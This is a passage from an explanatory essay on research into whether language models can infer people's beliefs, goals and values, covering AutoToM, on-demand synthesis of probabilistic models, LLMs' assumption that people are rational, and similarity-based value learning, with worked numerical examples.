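Both columns use GPT-4o, despite the gap between them. When a program combined GPT-4o's answers to small questions about what people would see, believe or do, it got three quarters of MMToM-QA right. GPT-4o got fewer than half right when it had to answer each whole question at once. It had much of the common sense, but didn't reliably draw the right conclusion from it. AutoToM still sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misses a mental state that matters, and the language model's estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

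### Writing a new model for each situation

Both systems, like Gordon's program, use a fixed set of factors that can influence a person. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) have a language model write new rules when a situation requires them. They propose that people similarly build a small mental model for each new problem from whatever knowledge seems relevant.

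Their situations are informal sports contests. A friend might tell you who won yesterday's canoe races and that one rower had an old oar, and you have to guess who is strong, who tried hard, and who will win next. The system works in stages:

1. A language model translates the results and questions into code. The code refers to things like "strength" that nothing has defined yet.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which factors depend on which.
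3. It turns this into a program that can generate imaginary tournaments at random.
4. A standard algorithm runs the program many times, throws away every tournament that conflicts with the known results, and reads the answers off the rest.

Suppose half of all rowers in the program are strong. A strong rower slacks off and loses one race in five, and a weak one always loses. If the program generates 1,000 rowers, all 500 weak ones lose, and so do 100 of the strong ones. If you hear that Beth lost, the chance that she is strong is therefore 100 in 600, or 17 per cent. If you then hear that she had injured her wrist, a hand-written model with only strength and effort cannot represent the injury. A new program with a rule that injured rowers always lose would put the chance back at 50 per cent, because she would have lost whether she was strong or weak.

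Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments. In the first, 78 participants read detailed explanations of how each sport worked. In the second, another 80 had to rely on their own knowledge for most of this. In the third, 20 people judged contests to which others had added details, such as injuries and performance-enhancing drugs. The system matched people's judgements better than its language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did on its own, whether the model answered immediately or reasoned in writing first. The system's answers were about as close to people's as the answers of one half of the participants were to those of the other half.

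The stages, the sampling algorithm and the examples in the prompts are all hand-written. The examples helped the language model considerably. Its prompt for writing a tug-of-war program included finished programs for canoe racing and biathlon, which have much the same structure. The final check on a new program tests only whether it runs. Since there were no real athletes, the only available measure of success was whether the results matched people's judgements, as it was for the model of a triangle looking for Mexican food.

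Later systems, such as the 2026 household helper MindZero, leave still more of the work to language models. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan hopes for machines that learn people's norms and values as well as their goals. So far, the goals in these tests have been things like collecting gems and setting tables, which hardly anyone would dispute.

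### Gambles and sweets

A language model's prediction of how a person with a given goal would act depends on how rational the model assumes people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured this assumption in two ways, using five models from early 2024.

The models first predicted human choices in the 9,831 pairs of gambles that Peterson and colleagues had used, sometimes answering at once and sometimes reasoning in writing first. In the other task, they inferred preferences from choices. Somebody chooses one of several groups of sweets, and the observer judges how strongly this suggests that she likes one particular sweet. If she takes a single black sweet instead of a red one and a blue one together, she probably likes black sweets a lot, but we learn very little from her choice if the black sweet was the only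 option. People had already ranked 47 such choices in an earlier experiment, and a second version replaced the sweets with electric shocks. The models compared the choices two at a time, which takes 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 comparisons.

The figures below are correlations for GPT-4o, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Compared with | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | What people chose | 0.48 | 0.61 |
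| Gambles | Always taking the higher expected value | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Sweets | What people inferred about the chooser | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Shocks | What people inferred about the chooser | 0.51 | 0.87 |

After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen.

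Reasoning also made the models too certain. It raised every model's correlation with real choices, but it also increased the squared error for three of the four models tested with and without reasoning. After reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, so they in effect predicted that everyone would choose alike. If 60 per cent of people take a gamble and a model predicts that all of them will, the squared error is 0.16, which is about what GPT-4o scored. Prospect theory without noise did badly for the same reason.

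So GPT-4o predicted people's inferences about one another very well, but was mediocre at predicting what they do. Liu and colleagues explain this by a finding from psychology that people expect others to be more rational than they are. In the task with sweets, a model of a rational chooser with only a little noise had a correlation of 0.98 with people's inferences. On this account, the language models have learned people's common sense about one another, including their tendency to overestimate how rational others are.

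The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tasks differ in difficulty as well as direction. Choosing between sweets is easy, so an observer who assumes that the chooser knows what she likes will usually be right. Working out the expected value of a gamble is hard, and some participants in this online dataset may have been clicking almost at random. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask people to predict others' choices between the same gambles. If people had made the same errors as GPT-4o, that would be much stronger evidence that the errors come from common sense. They cite an earlier study that also suggests this, in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they really were.

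The implications of the two figures for value learning depend on what designers want. Steiner wanted a machine to model people as people model one another, and by that standard 0.97 is a success and 0.61 hardly matters. But a helper that copied people's assumption that others are rational would conclude from Anna's lottery ticket that she enjoys owning lottery tickets, and buy her more. Common sense also includes knowing that friends can be bad at judging odds, but the experiments with sweets gave nobody a reason to use that knowledge.

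### How much depends on the wording

People disagree about whether language models understand minds at all. Liu and colleagues cite studies on both sides. In one of them, from 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman reports that the models "fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks". A model that has seen the standard puzzle about false beliefs many times may only be repeating the standard answer.

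The newer results show similar but milder unreliability. Asking GPT-4o to reason in writing raised its agreement with people about sweets from 0.65 to 0.97, so the same model can make different inferences about the same person depending on the prompt. Replacing sweets with shocks lowered the agreement to 0.87, though people also follow the rational model less closely when shocks are involved.

In the tests of AutoToM, one rival method prompted GPT-4o to take the character's perspective before answering. This raised its score on beliefs about beliefs from 50 to 71 per cent, but lowered it from 64 to 48 per cent on the test with several people. AutoToM itself did worse when it considered every event in a story than when it chose the relevant ones, presumably because the irrelevant events were distracting.

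These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But a high average can hide this sort of weakness. A household robot's owners will make requests in their own words, and they won't know which phrasing would have produced a better guess about what they want.

### Learning what is wrong from a few examples

A language model could also help more modestly, by telling a learner which things are alike. Suppose a robot steals a sweet and its owner tells it off. It should then avoid stealing wallets too, without having to try it first. That depends on whether it represents the two thefts as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether learners pick up people's values faster, and do less harm while learning, if they judge similarity the way people do.

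In a simple case, the learner knows the scores of two actions, *y*₀ and *y*₁, and has to predict the score of a third. If each known action is equally similar to the new one, the prediction is

*c*ₙ(*y*₀ + *y*₁) / (1 + *c*ₖ),

where *c*ₙ is the similarity between the new action and each known one, and *c*ₖ is the similarity between the two known actions. Suppose that stealing a sweet scores −2 and stealing a wallet −3, and the new action is taking food from the neighbour's fridge. With a human-like *c*ₙ of 0.7 and *c*ₖ of 0.6, the prediction is 0.7 × (−5) / 1.6 ≈ −2.2. If the learner puts *c*ₙ at only 0.4, perhaps because it counts raiding the fridge as a kind of shopping, the prediction rises to −1.25 and the robot is more likely to try it. An equally large mistake about the two known actions, with *c*ₖ at 0.3, changes the prediction only to −2.7. Wynn and colleagues show that this holds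 more generally. Misjudging how new actions relate to old ones does more damage than misjudging how the old ones relate to each other.

They then ran simulations in which a learner had 1,000 turns. On each turn it chose one of ten actions, taken from a set of 50 described in words, and received a score based on human judgements. The similarities came from various language models, and the learner couldn't change them. Learners with more human-like similarities learned faster, took fewer harmful actions and generalised better to actions they hadn't seen. This held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness. These results are stronger evidence than those of an earlier simulation with invented scores, where the researchers had calculated the ideal similarities from the same scores the learner had to discover, so its success was almost guaranteed.

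Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient, and the formula shows why. If the owner praised theft instead of punishing it, both scores and the prediction would change sign. The same similarities would then help the robot learn to steal from fridges just as quickly. A learner can use similarities copied from people to group actions, but somebody still has to specify which ones are bad, as with Armstrong's minus signs.

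### Talking about wants and acting on them

Steiner argued that a machine trained only to predict people would come to describe them in units finer than wants. Training on text weakens this argument, because text already describes people in everyday terms such as wants. To continue a sentence about why Charlie put on his trainers, it helps to know that people put on trainers when they want to go to the gym, and a record of his cells would not help. Text also describes Charlie and the gym at the same level. If the gym moves across the road, people will write that its members now go there, and a model that expected them to keep visiting the old building would predict the text badly. So training to predict text rewards copying the everyday model of people. GPT-4o's agreement with people about the sweets is good evidence that this works, at least in simple cases.

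Steiner could reply that a network can produce the right sentences without anything inside it that corresponds to a want. That may not matter to designers who only read the answers, but it matters more when the system acts. In CLIPS, a line of hand-written code makes the robot choose whatever takes Anna the least effort given her likely goals, so its estimate of those goals directly controls what it does. Nobody has written such a line for a language model that acts by itself, so it may describe Anna's wants perfectly and still choose its actions on some other basis.

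The available experiments don't test this directly, but they do compare models' own choices with people's. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose between the gambles itself, its choices after reasoning had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, close to the 0.94 for its predictions of other people's choices. Both its choices and its predictions differed from what people actually chose.

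In a gambling task with coloured boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that Gemini avoided risk more than people do, while Claude and DeepSeek strongly sought it. Gemini also favoured red boxes. These models presumably learned from much of the same writing about risk, so that writing alone doesn't determine how they gamble. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave many language models experiments that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but often answered questions about beliefs rationally. Telling the models to be rational reduced their biases, so a prompt can change a model's choices without changing what it has learned about people.

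This shows that designers can't assume a language model will act on what it knows about Anna's wants, though it doesn't show that the model would ignore that knowledge. The commenter who expected common sense to develop by itself had already identified getting a model to act on it as the harder half of the problem.

A language model's common sense also depends on whose writing it learned from. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes many mistakes from books, articles and blog posts, so a model trained on them may get too favourable an impression of how people think. Giving the models a demographic profile of the person choosing left their predictions much the same. The date of the text matters too. A language model trained on the books of 1600 would presumably attribute a man's bad temper to an excess of yellow bile, and its explanations would closely match those of people at the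 time.

Present-day writers also disagree. Charlie eats Doritos and wishes he didn't, and snack advertisements and diet books give opposite accounts of what people like him want. A model trained on both can explain each account fluently. If its designers ask only "What does the human want?", the answer may depend on which kind of writing the rest of the prompt resembles.
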